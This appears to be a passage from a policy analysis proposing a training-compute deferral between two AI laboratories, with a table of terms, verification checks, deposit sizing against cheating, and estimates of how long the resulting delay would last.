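| Trigger | An outside evaluator finds that a model from either laboratory can complete an agreed set of AI research tasks without human help. Within seven days both stop any run that would take a model above 10^27 FLOP, counting all its earlier training. |
| Proof | Each lists all its clusters, including rented ones. Resident evaluators compare chip records with power use every week. |
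| Existing weights | Both may keep using and selling their current models. Each model may receive at most 10^26 FLOP of further training. |
| Clusters | They stay open for customers and smaller runs. The laboratories must declare any new chips. |
| Expiry | The deferral ends after 180 days. The laboratories may renew it once, if the government agrees. |
| Breach | The accused laboratory has five days to explain. If the evaluators confirm the breach, they publish it, the other laboratory is free to resume, and the offender loses a deposit. |

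Counting earlier training towards the limit stops a laboratory from evading it by splitting one large run into several small ones. Weekly checks are frequent enough for the declared clusters. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, a laboratory using those clusters would need about 58 days to reach the limit and could get only about 12 percent of the way between checks. To reach it in secret within the 180 days, the laboratory would need about 64,000 undeclared chips running the whole time. A cluster that big would be hard to hide from an intelligence service, but the evaluators might miss it if the laboratory rented the chips through another company.

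The deposit must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If a successful breach would be worth $2 billion and the evaluators have an 80 percent chance of catching it in time to remove the gain, the expected gain is $400 million. The laboratory would lose the deposit 80 percent of the time, so 80 percent of the deposit must exceed $400 million, which requires a deposit of more than $500 million.

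If both laboratories comply, neither will have trained its deferred model when the agreement ends. They will still have their existing weights and know-how, and they will have kept learning from smaller experiments. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a run at the limit after six months will be equivalent to one about 1.7 times as large at the start.

The programme is the layer most likely to persist. Alder and Birch keep their staff, customers and clusters, and can still buy more chips. Without the agreement, each planned run would take about 174 days. If the laboratories double their computing power during the six-month deferral, they can then complete the same run in 87 days, finishing on day 267. The new models would be delayed by only about three months. A freeze on new chips would preserve the full delay, but the laboratories would be giving up growth as well as time,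 and would probably want much more in return.
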